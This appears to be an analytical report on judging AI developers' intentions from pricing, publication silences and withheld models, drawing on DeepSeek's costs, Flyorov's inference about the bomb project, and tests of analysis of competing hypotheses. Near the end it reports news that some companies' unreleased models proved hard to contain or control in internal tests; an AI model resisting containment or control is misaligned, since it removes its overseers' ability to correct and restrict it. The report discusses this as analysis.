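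DeepSeek as a whole had a net loss of about 715 million yuan over the seven months, despite an overall gross margin of 44.6%, The Standard reports. That implies roughly 930 million yuan of other costs, such as research and salaries. Whether DeepSeek sells below cost therefore depends on the measure. Its API prices are above its variable cost, but its total revenue doesn't cover its total cost. The latter is true of many start-ups, and was true of OpenAI when DeepSeek published its 2025 figures.

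### The "$6 million model"

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure comes from its December 2024 technical report on V3. Training took about 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work would have lasted about 57 days.

The same report stated that the sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. Many readers missed this. The China Academy, for instance, wrote that China had built one of the world's finest models "with just $6 million" while American companies spent billions. It was comparing the cost of one run with whole companies' budgets.

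Patel and colleagues compared the cost figure for DeepSeek's training run to one item on a product's bill of materials. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, about 90 times the cost of the run. They also estimated that Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing only training runs, DeepSeek's may have been several times cheaper than an American one, which is impressive but believable.

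Anyone who misread DeepSeek as claiming to have built a whole AI company for $6 million had good reason to suspect a lie, much as Soviet engineers suspected a cover story when the Shuttle's promised savings proved impossible. But a company trying to mislead its rivals would probably not have listed the excluded costs beside the figure.

### What other hosts reveal

Open weights let outsiders check costs in a way the judges in *Matsushita* could not. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model without bearing the training cost. If several unconnected hosts can stay in business at a given price, the developer is probably not losing money on running the model at that price either.

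Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a price list from one such host, gives a price of $0.18 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charged $0.28 for this smaller model until August 2026, apparently more than an outside host needed to charge. One host could be selling at a loss to attract customers, so the comparison becomes more reliable as more hosts charge similar prices.

Hosts also sell different qualities of service. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* explains that the price of a token depends on choices such as how quickly each user receives an answer. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that V4-Pro's hardware cost at one speed setting is between $1.41 and $5.92, depending on the chips. An analyst who assumed the fast service and the wrong chip could mistakenly conclude that DeepSeek was selling far below cost.

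A developer that releases its model openly has less to gain from driving rivals out of business with low prices, because other companies can still host the model after those rivals are gone. DeepSeek's low prices did not keep such hosts away. *DeepSeek Debrief* found that use of R1 and V3 on outside hosts grew nearly twentyfold after R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the traffic fell every month.

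### When DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek's August 2026 price rise looked at first like the recoupment stage of a predatory plan. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) had reported a first surcharge in June. From 16 August, V4-Pro's output price rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. The steepest increase was for cached input, which rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan at peak hours, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) took its headline figure from that increase.

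But no major competitor had left the market in the twelve weeks since the May cut, so DeepSeek had no new power over its customers. The rise also largely reversed the cut. If $0.87 was a quarter of the earlier price, that price was $3.48, and the new price was 14% above it at busy hours and 43% below it at other times. DeepSeek said that it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and a cheaper off-peak rate encourages customers to use idle chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) described the company as needing to start making money, and DeepSeek was by then preparing to list its shares. Chip shortages and new investors explain the rise at least as well as a plan to exploit customers after driving out rivals.

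Zhou reports that DeepSeek partly reversed the increase in September, lowering some prices when a new model, V4.1 Flash, needed a quarter as much of the most expensive memory. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded a price of $0.18 for output from the July version of V4 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, on 26 November. DeepSeek had announced $0.66 to $1.32 in August. The tracker attributes the $0.18 price to DeepSeek, but that price had switched between $0.30 and $0.18 three times in ten days, which looks more like several hosts undercutting one another.

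Competition from free copies is weaker for larger models, which fewer companies can run. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the August version of V4-Pro at $3.96, matching DeepSeek's increased peak price instead of undercutting it. Customers content with the April version could buy it on OpenRouter in November for about $1.55.

A developer can also use its licence to protect its prices. Xinhua reports that Moonshot lets small and medium-sized organisations run Kimi K3 themselves but restricts large cloud companies from selling access to it. An analyst should therefore read the licence before assuming that outside hosts will hold a price down. Moonshot's terms make recoupment easier than DeepSeek's do, although a company can want to protect its income without planning to drive out rivals.

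### Subsidy

A government that wants influence abroad more than money might fund a developer's losses even if no private company could recover them. The recoupment test can't rule this out, because it assumes that the seller hopes to recover its losses. The analyst then has to look for evidence of government funding.

The evidence suggests that DeepSeek's funding was mainly private. Its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid its costs until mid-2026. The state fund took a small stake later, in a round where Sacra lists the internet company Tencent as the largest outside investor. Provincial vouchers may have made computing cheaper for some Chinese developers, but a voucher for half the bill couldn't account for a seventyfold price gap like the one between V2 and GPT-4 Turbo.

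DeepSeek also doesn't charge a high price at home and a low one abroad, the pattern that made the Japanese companies look suspicious in *Matsushita*. In August 2026 it charged 27 yuan per million tokens at peak hours in China and $3.96 for the same tokens elsewhere. At the exchange rate implied by The Information's revenue figures, 27 yuan was worth $4.02, so foreign customers paid within about 2% of the domestic price.

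Not all Chinese developers have chosen low prices. Zhou finds that most set their prices according to the market position they want, and that Moonshot stresses performance more than cost. A state campaign to flood foreign markets would probably have produced more uniform prices.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Patel and colleagues had already written in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

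Defenders of the accused companies dispute how much distillation matters more than whether it happens. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap between the two countries' models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

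Distillation can save a lot of research. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, mostly produced by R1, to teach small models to reason. Buying that many answers from Fable 5, at 5,000 tokens each and $50 per million tokens, would cost a company $200,000. Generating and checking good examples without a stronger model could cost far more.

But these savings are in development, while the below-cost test concerns the cost of serving each customer. Distillation affects that cost only indirectly, by helping a smaller, cheaper model reach a given quality. It can't explain why outside hosts, which do no training, can serve DeepSeek's models cheaply. It does help explain how a developer with little revenue can keep producing good models and therefore afford modest prices for years.

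Distillation is also weak evidence that a developer wants to harm American companies, because a developer trying to save money would do it too. The harm can be serious whatever the motive, because the American company pays for the research and then has to compete with a cheaper product that benefited from it.

### American price cuts seen from China

Liu saw OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna as defensive and noted that Anthropic had also dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. Xinhua reported a harsher interpretation from within the industry, that OpenAI was using its size to raise barriers to entry and squeeze competitors that rented their computing power and were not yet profitable. That is close to Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, with the American company as the predator. In October, *硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体,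 described the free credits that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving customers as a "subsidy war".

The suspicion is no less plausible than its American counterpart, and OpenAI has the greater financial resources that the theory requires. But it is harder to check because OpenAI keeps Luna's weights private, so no independent host can show what the model costs to run.

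## What does it mean when a developer withholds a model or stops publishing?

Outsiders can test the answers of a hosted model such as Luna, but when a developer withholds a model altogether or stops publishing research, they can only interpret the absence. Most absences have several possible causes, but some are strong evidence. In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist in military service, wrote to Stalin to urge a programme of nuclear research. He had noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals, and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project to build an atomic bomb.

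### How American physicists stopped publishing

Physicists themselves began the censorship of fission research. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933. After the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939 their experiments had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which might split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Fermi still thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he agreed to a delay because Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outnumbered him.

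Szilard's friends won support from British physicists, a Washington laboratory and John Tate, editor of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. They doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They had also seen American press reports suggesting that the important results were already out. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which helped start official research in Britain and Germany. Columbia's physicists then published too.

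American physicists tried again in 1940, starting with individual papers. Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor. George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured carbon wrongly that year and gave up on it, so Fermi's result could have helped them a great deal.

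In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on neptunium, whose production is the first step in making plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his group controlled all American publication on the subject. The government took no part, although an admiral had suggested in April that the physicists might censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

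### Why Flyorov could trust the silence

Flyorov was unusually well placed to notice the gap. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron striking it. They reported this in *Physical Review*, and no American physicist responded.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Out in the open* (2004) that an abrupt silence on one of the hottest topics in science was bound to look suspicious. A rough calculation supports this. A review article of January 1940 cited nearly 100 papers on fission from the first year after fission was discovered. If papers had normally appeared at random, at an average of two a month, in the American journals Flyorov could find, the chance of seeing none for six months would be e^(−12), or about six in a million.

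Ball goes too far in writing that the missing papers could mean only that the Americans were making a bomb. The calculation rules out chance, but the war gave physicists other reasons to stop publishing. Many had moved to radar work. A wartime item in TIME reported that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish. It also reported that American scientific bodies had openly announced "voluntary censorship" of journals. Flyorov's inference was sound because papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, while papers on other subjects had only become scarcer.

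Timing also helped Flyorov. When Breit's censorship began in mid-1940, the American government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing, and President Roosevelt did not approve serious work on a bomb until October 1941. A Soviet physicist who had drawn Flyorov's conclusion in 1940 would have mistaken a precaution for a weapons project. The silence was then evidence only that leading American physicists thought fission was too dangerous to discuss in public.

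A government could hardly have staged such a silence to alarm its rivals, because it would have had to persuade dozens of ambitious scientists to give up credit for their work. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 letters and articles that Tate sent for publication in March 1946, including two, submitted in early 1941, that reported the discovery of plutonium. The difficulty of stopping so many people from publishing made the silence close to an index in Jervis's sense.

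### What espionage added

Flyorov's letter to Stalin probably did less than his reputation suggests. He had first written to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and received no answer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the second letter. In a 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference.

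Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. According to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's book, a spy in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), Holloway says that the British scientific report behind that decision reached Moscow in October. According to the report, 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb.

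The Soviet government did nothing with the report for almost a year. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that would take years to build could not stop them. Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected that information this good might be a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after separate information about German work on a bomb reached him. Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit secret reports with raising the Kremlin's interest. Popular accounts such as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* focus on Flyorov and mention intelligence only as confirmation.

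The spy's report and the missing papers were independent evidence, because a spy in London had no influence over American journals. If an analyst had started with a 10% probability that the Western Allies were trying to build a bomb, and thought each piece of evidence four times as likely if they were, the two together would have raised the probability to 64%. But Peierls notes that the Soviet government consulted several scientists without telling them what its spies had found, so they could not combine the two.

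### Testing for the same conditions in AI

A gap in publication is good evidence of a hidden project only if the gap would be unlikely without such a project. Flyorov's case met most of the conditions for this, but two recent gaps in AI publication met few of them.

| Condition | American fission papers, 1940–42 | Google DeepMind's papers since 2025 | DeepSeek's next model after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
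| Observers had good reason to expect publication | Yes, from the pace of earlier papers | Yes, from the laboratory's record | Only from press reports of a planned date |
| Publication stopped suddenly | Within a few weeks | No, some papers now come out later or not at all | No, DeepSeek kept releasing other models |
| Many independent authors stopped | Yes, across the United States | No, one company | No, one company |
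| Ordinary explanations were unlikely | Partly, since war work had thinned every journal | No | No |

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun vetting research papers more strictly. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the story, says the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely. All three articles rely on the same interviews, so an analyst should count them as one source.

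According to a personal blog, joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the rules spare researchers wasted effort by settling early what they can publish. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders would have trouble noticing an embargo. If a laboratory writes 30 strategic papers a year and holds each for six months, outsiders see 15 fewer in the first year, then 30 a year again, each six months old.

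Commercial secrecy explains these limits well. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors built their products on it. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the company would not release such work now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others, or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Military secrecy would not explain withholding either kind of work, though a foreign analyst might suspect a military reason because of Google's dispute with its staff over defence contracts.

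A company may also publish fewer papers because its priorities have changed. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, citing a July 2026 *Financial Times* report, says that Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If DeepMind published fewer biology papers after that, an observer might mistake the effect of the reassignment for secrecy.

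A company's promise to publish can make its silence more informative. Google had promised at an international summit to report on the safety of its models. Fortune (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and published a six-page safety document three weeks later. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had helped test the model. The delay is good evidence that Google gave the report a lower priority than the launch, but weaker evidence that the tests had gone badly, since a company in a hurry would also be late.

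### The wait for DeepSeek's next model

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and V4, the next model observers accepted as its successor, did not appear until April 2026. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company planned to release R2 by early May and hoped to do so sooner. DeepSeek had never announced a date, so the apparent delay was measured against other people's expectations.

The 15-month wait was long but not extraordinary. DeepSeek had released V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December, about seven months apart. If major models came out at random at that average rate, about 12% of gaps would last 15 months or more. Observers could reasonably ask what had gone wrong, but they had much less to explain than Flyorov did.

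Press reports offered two main explanations. The Information reported in June 2025 that Liang Wenfeng was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and that a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips in China would make it hard for customers to run the model. In August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by officials, had tried to train the model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's when training failed. These explanations overlap, because a company with enough Nvidia chips would have had less reason to try Huawei's.

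Trade secrecy is a less convincing explanation. DeepSeek updated R1 in May, released new versions of V3 in August, September and December, and described R1's training in *Nature*, which a company that had decided to hide its methods would probably not have done. The *Financial Times* account relied on unnamed people, but it gave a specific cause that embarrassed both the company and the officials who had promoted Huawei. If it is accurate, the delay is better evidence of Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency in chips than of any plan by DeepSeek.

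Delays are also common at companies with plenty of chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing coding ability. An analyst in Beijing who knew only that the model was late could have wrongly inferred a more sinister reason.

### Why developers withhold finished models

When a developer says it has a model but won't release it, people stop debating whether it is hiding something and start debating why. They usually suggest safety, marketing, a lack of computing power or a wish to influence regulation. Each of these motives should be visible in the developer's other actions.

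| Main reason | Other conduct it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety | The developer tests for the danger it names, helps people at risk to prepare, and accepts a real loss |
| Marketing | It publicises the model heavily, makes claims that outside testers cannot confirm, and sells access while interest is high |
| Lack of computing power | It sets high prices or usage limits, and widens access when it gets more chips or a cheaper version |
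| Regulatory aims | It cites the model when asking for particular rules, especially rules that would burden its competitors more |

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version less than a tenth of that size. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

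A lack of computing power can't explain OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the model, because people who download a model run it on their own machines. The safety explanation has reasonable support, since OpenAI published in stages, worked with outside researchers on the risks, and released the model after looking for harm and finding little. But OpenAI had no product to sell at the time and gave up almost nothing by waiting, so a company with no interest in safety could have done the same.

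Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and the announcement did attract far more attention than an ordinary research paper. OpenAI also had reason to want attention, since it set up a for-profit arm in March and secured a billion dollars from Microsoft in July. But it could have kept the publicity without releasing the full model, and the type of danger it described was real, even if GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of it. The regulatory explanation has the least support. OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the effects of such models more systematically, but it didn't ask for rules that would have hampered competitors.

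In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as the one OpenAI had withheld. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. If outsiders can match a withheld model that cheaply, withholding it delays them only briefly. OpenAI's announcement may even have shortened the delay by showing others that the result was worth copying.

OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API in 2020 and never published the weights. It gave safety as one reason, but keeping the weights private also protected its income. An analyst who had decided in 2019 that OpenAI withheld models for safety would have needed to judge the GPT-3 decision separately.

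#### Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. In an essay on its safety views, Anthropic said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, and had begun to offer it publicly once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* uses Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a case study of a costly signal. It argues that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue, and that the company wanted to avoid the hurried competition that ChatGPT set off. It also finds that hardly anyone noticed the signal, because Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document.

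A larger weakness of the signal is that outsiders learned of the sacrifice only after it was over. During 2022, they could not tell a company holding back a finished model from a company with no model. When Anthropic explained the delay, it was launching a product and had reason to describe the decision favourably.

The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. For judging intent, the relevant loss is the one Anthropic expected in 2022, when few people foresaw how popular chatbots would become. Even OpenAI was surprised by the demand for ChatGPT. If Anthropic's managers thought Claude had a one in ten chance of earning $500 million in its first year, they gave up an expected $50 million. In hindsight, the loss might look ten times as large.

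Marketing is a poor explanation for the delay because Anthropic barely advertised it, and no regulatory campaign depended on it. Scarce computing power is harder to rule out. Anthropic was a year old and might have struggled to serve the public while training new models, although it did not give this as a reason. Internal documents from 2022 comparing the cost of serving customers with the risk of starting a race would show whether limited computing power or concern about a race explains the delay.

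Anthropic's later conduct is ambiguous. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed GPT-4 on most common tests, so it was no longer holding back models that led the field. A skeptic of the safety explanation can say that the restraint ended when there was money to be made. A defender can reply that Anthropic had held back to avoid starting a race, and that this reason no longer applied once ChatGPT had started one.

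Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET paper, sat on OpenAI's board. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic. People who judge a company's signals may have ties to its competitors, and companies will react to the judgement as well as to the signal.

#### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software. It wanted them to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools, and offered them up to $100 million of free use.

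This is better evidence for the safety explanation than the earlier cases, because Anthropic gave access to the people who could reduce the danger it had named. Independent testing also showed that the danger was real, which counts against the idea that the warning was empty marketing, although it was also good publicity. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

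Scarce computing power probably contributed. A draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as very expensive to run. Although Anthropic had apparently written the draft for publication, a company would have little reason to invent that drawback. The $100 million of free use doesn't show that Anthropic had chips to spare, because it would be a small commitment for a company of its size.

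Anthropic also had a regulatory interest. It had campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports and for laws on advanced AI, and it demonstrated Mythos to members of Congress in May. The demonstration could serve safety, sales and lobbying at once. CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can contradict each other. Customers might conclude that Anthropic has the best model, while legislators conclude that such models are too dangerous to sell freely.

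The timing of wider access could have helped to separate these motives. Release after the partners had fixed the worst flaws would have supported the safety explanation, and release after a new data centre opened would have supported the scarcity explanation. But timing stopped being a useful test when the American government withdrew Mythos in June, because Anthropic no longer made the decision alone.

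A Chinese analyst might care less about why Anthropic restricted Mythos than about who received it. Most of the partners Anthropic named were American companies, so a decision meant to protect software everywhere also gave American organisations first use of a tool that could find flaws in Chinese systems. That decision could leave Beijing worse off even if Anthropic's safety motive was sincere. According to the House committees' joint report, a Chinese open-weight model had become comparable to Mythos at building exploits by September, so the head start lasted about five months.

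### The models that outsiders never see

Outsiders know about GPT-2, the early Claude and Mythos because their developers chose to announce them. A developer has much more reason to announce a model it withheld out of caution than one it shelved because it was disappointing, costly or embarrassing. Suppose a company withholds 20 models, four for safety and 16 for other reasons, and announces all four of the safety cases but only one of the others. Outsiders will see five withheld models and conclude that the company acted out of caution 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

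Selective publication can mislead rivals even when every published result is accurate. If Google's models win half of 100 internal comparisons, and DeepMind publishes every win but only ten of the 50 losses, Google's models will win 83% of the published comparisons. A rival who relied on those papers would overestimate Google's strength.

Withholding models can lead a rival to underestimate a developer's strength. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed their companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal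 use only.

Employees who talk to journalists in this way may exaggerate, and stories about a powerful secret model can help a company's valuation. But saying that an employer can't control its best product is an odd way to promote it. The companies' replies are also easier to explain if the models exist. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

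Comparisons between countries depend on assumptions about how long each side withholds its models. Estimates such as Graylin's, which puts Chinese models two to three months behind American ones, compare only released models. If American companies hold their best models for six months before release and Chinese companies publish immediately, a public gap of three months means a real gap of nine. If both hold their models for six months, the real gap is three. Liang reportedly promised that DeepSeek would not keep a stronger model than the one it publishes. This is some evidence about one Chinese company, but outsiders can't check it.

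Staff could fill some of these gaps, but their silence isn't reliable evidence either. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration at DeepMind's London laboratory over contracts that restrict what employees may say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), some of the contracts ban criticism for life. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new recruits. An analyst who has heard more alarm from inside OpenAI and Anthropic than from inside Google can't infer that Google's unreleased models are safer.

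### Announcing that something is secret

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects data from eavesdroppers. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses they had found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

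Breit's committee hid its papers without announcing the discoveries in them. The companies kept the details secret but revealed that weaknesses existed and that AI could find them, which is useful to a rival. Peierls pointed out that Soviet scientists who copied the American bomb had the advantage of knowing that it would work. Foreign cryptographers likewise now know that a search is worthwhile. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for disclosing such discoveries carefully without slowing research, because nobody can assume that they will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

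Safety is a good explanation for the companies' restrictions, since publishing a method of breaking codes before anyone has replaced them could do serious harm. Marketing is a weaker explanation, because the companies could have advertised their models' ability without mentioning restrictions. A lack of computing power doesn't obviously explain why they would withhold findings they already have. The companies may also be policing themselves in the hope of avoiding a compulsory pause.

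The NSA's purpose is harder to judge. The agency protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, so it would want to keep these weaknesses quiet whether it meant to repair them or exploit them. Foreign governments will probably suspect it means to exploit them. The best evidence will be whether American officials tell companies and allies to replace particular methods of encryption, since that would mean giving up chances to spy in order to protect everyone who uses those methods. If months pass without such advice, suspicion will become more reasonable, although officials might need that long to find a replacement.

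## Do structured methods of analysis make these judgements better?

Intelligence agencies have tried to reduce errors of this kind by giving analysts written procedures. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations and tries to eliminate explanations instead of confirming one. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law required agencies to use techniques like this, and a British defence handbook also recommends ACH. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, complain that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, with little effort to test them.

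### How ACH works

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the explanation that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives eight steps for avoiding this:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and things that should have happened but didn't.
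3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time, and mark whether that evidence is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Work down the columns, trying to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
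6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive pieces of evidence were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, as well as the favourite.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

Suppose a company has postponed a new model, and an analyst is considering three explanations.

| Evidence | The company is short of chips | It found a safety problem | It is hiding a breakthrough |
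|---|---|---|---|
| It gives no reason for the delay | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It is still hiring researchers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It rents spare chips to another firm | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It has given outside testers the model | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first two rows fit every explanation, so an analyst should ignore them. Heuer compared such evidence to a patient's high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that the patient is ill but learns little about which illness it is. The third row fits a hidden breakthrough and a safety problem equally well. Only the last row separates those two explanations, and it counts against the breakthrough. An analyst who already suspected a breakthrough could still cite the first three rows as support.

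Removing such rows is safe only if the evidence is equally probable under every hypothesis. In the earlier example, a hostile company was one and a half times as likely as a commercial one to publish its weights, but most analysts would mark both cells "consistent" and delete the row. Losing one such row hardly matters, but losing several independent ones could change the conclusion. Heuer allowed analysts to write probabilities in the cells instead of words, which would avoid the problem.

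### What happened when researchers tested it

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation who had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. They randomly divided the trainees into two groups. One group learned ACH in a half-day session and then used it, while the other worked however it liked.

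Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The briefing gave each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each, so the researchers could work out the right answer with Bayes' rule, assuming the traits were independent. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango and 8% of being an Acanda.

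Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36%) chose Conda, compared with eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Conda made up 30% of the population in this puzzle and Acanda only 5%. The 12 traits alone slightly favour Acanda, so an analyst who weighed them perfectly but forgot these base rates would have chosen the least likely tribe. ACH has no step for base rates, and only three of the 25 people using it took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked in their own way.

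Few analysts in the ACH group fully followed the method. Only five ranked the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as the training required. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which was arguably better because it used more of the information. Nine gave a final answer that did not match their own matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts for whom the researchers could make this comparison were consistent.

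ACH did change some habits for the better. Fifteen of those using it checked how far their conclusion depended on particular pieces of evidence, and only one of the others did. Mandel and colleagues, who analysed the same 50 people's probability estimates, found that the ACH group was also much better at recognising which traits were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real value, against 0.17 for the others. Yet this did not improve their answers. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

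Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence problems are never this tidy. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. Their reply is convincing about weighing evidence but less so about finding explanations. The briefing named all four tribes, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would have missed, which may be its most useful function in judging intent.

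Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used messier evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and two informants graded by the police for reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another and with the probabilities they had earlier assigned to the same phrases.

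ACH gave no advantage on any of these checks. The cases came in mirror-image pairs that should have received mirror-image answers, but the answers of people using ACH differed by 22 percentage points within a pair, against 18 for the others. Evidence that people using ACH had rated as no better than a coin toss should not have affected their scores, but it moved those scores about a third as much as conclusive evidence did.

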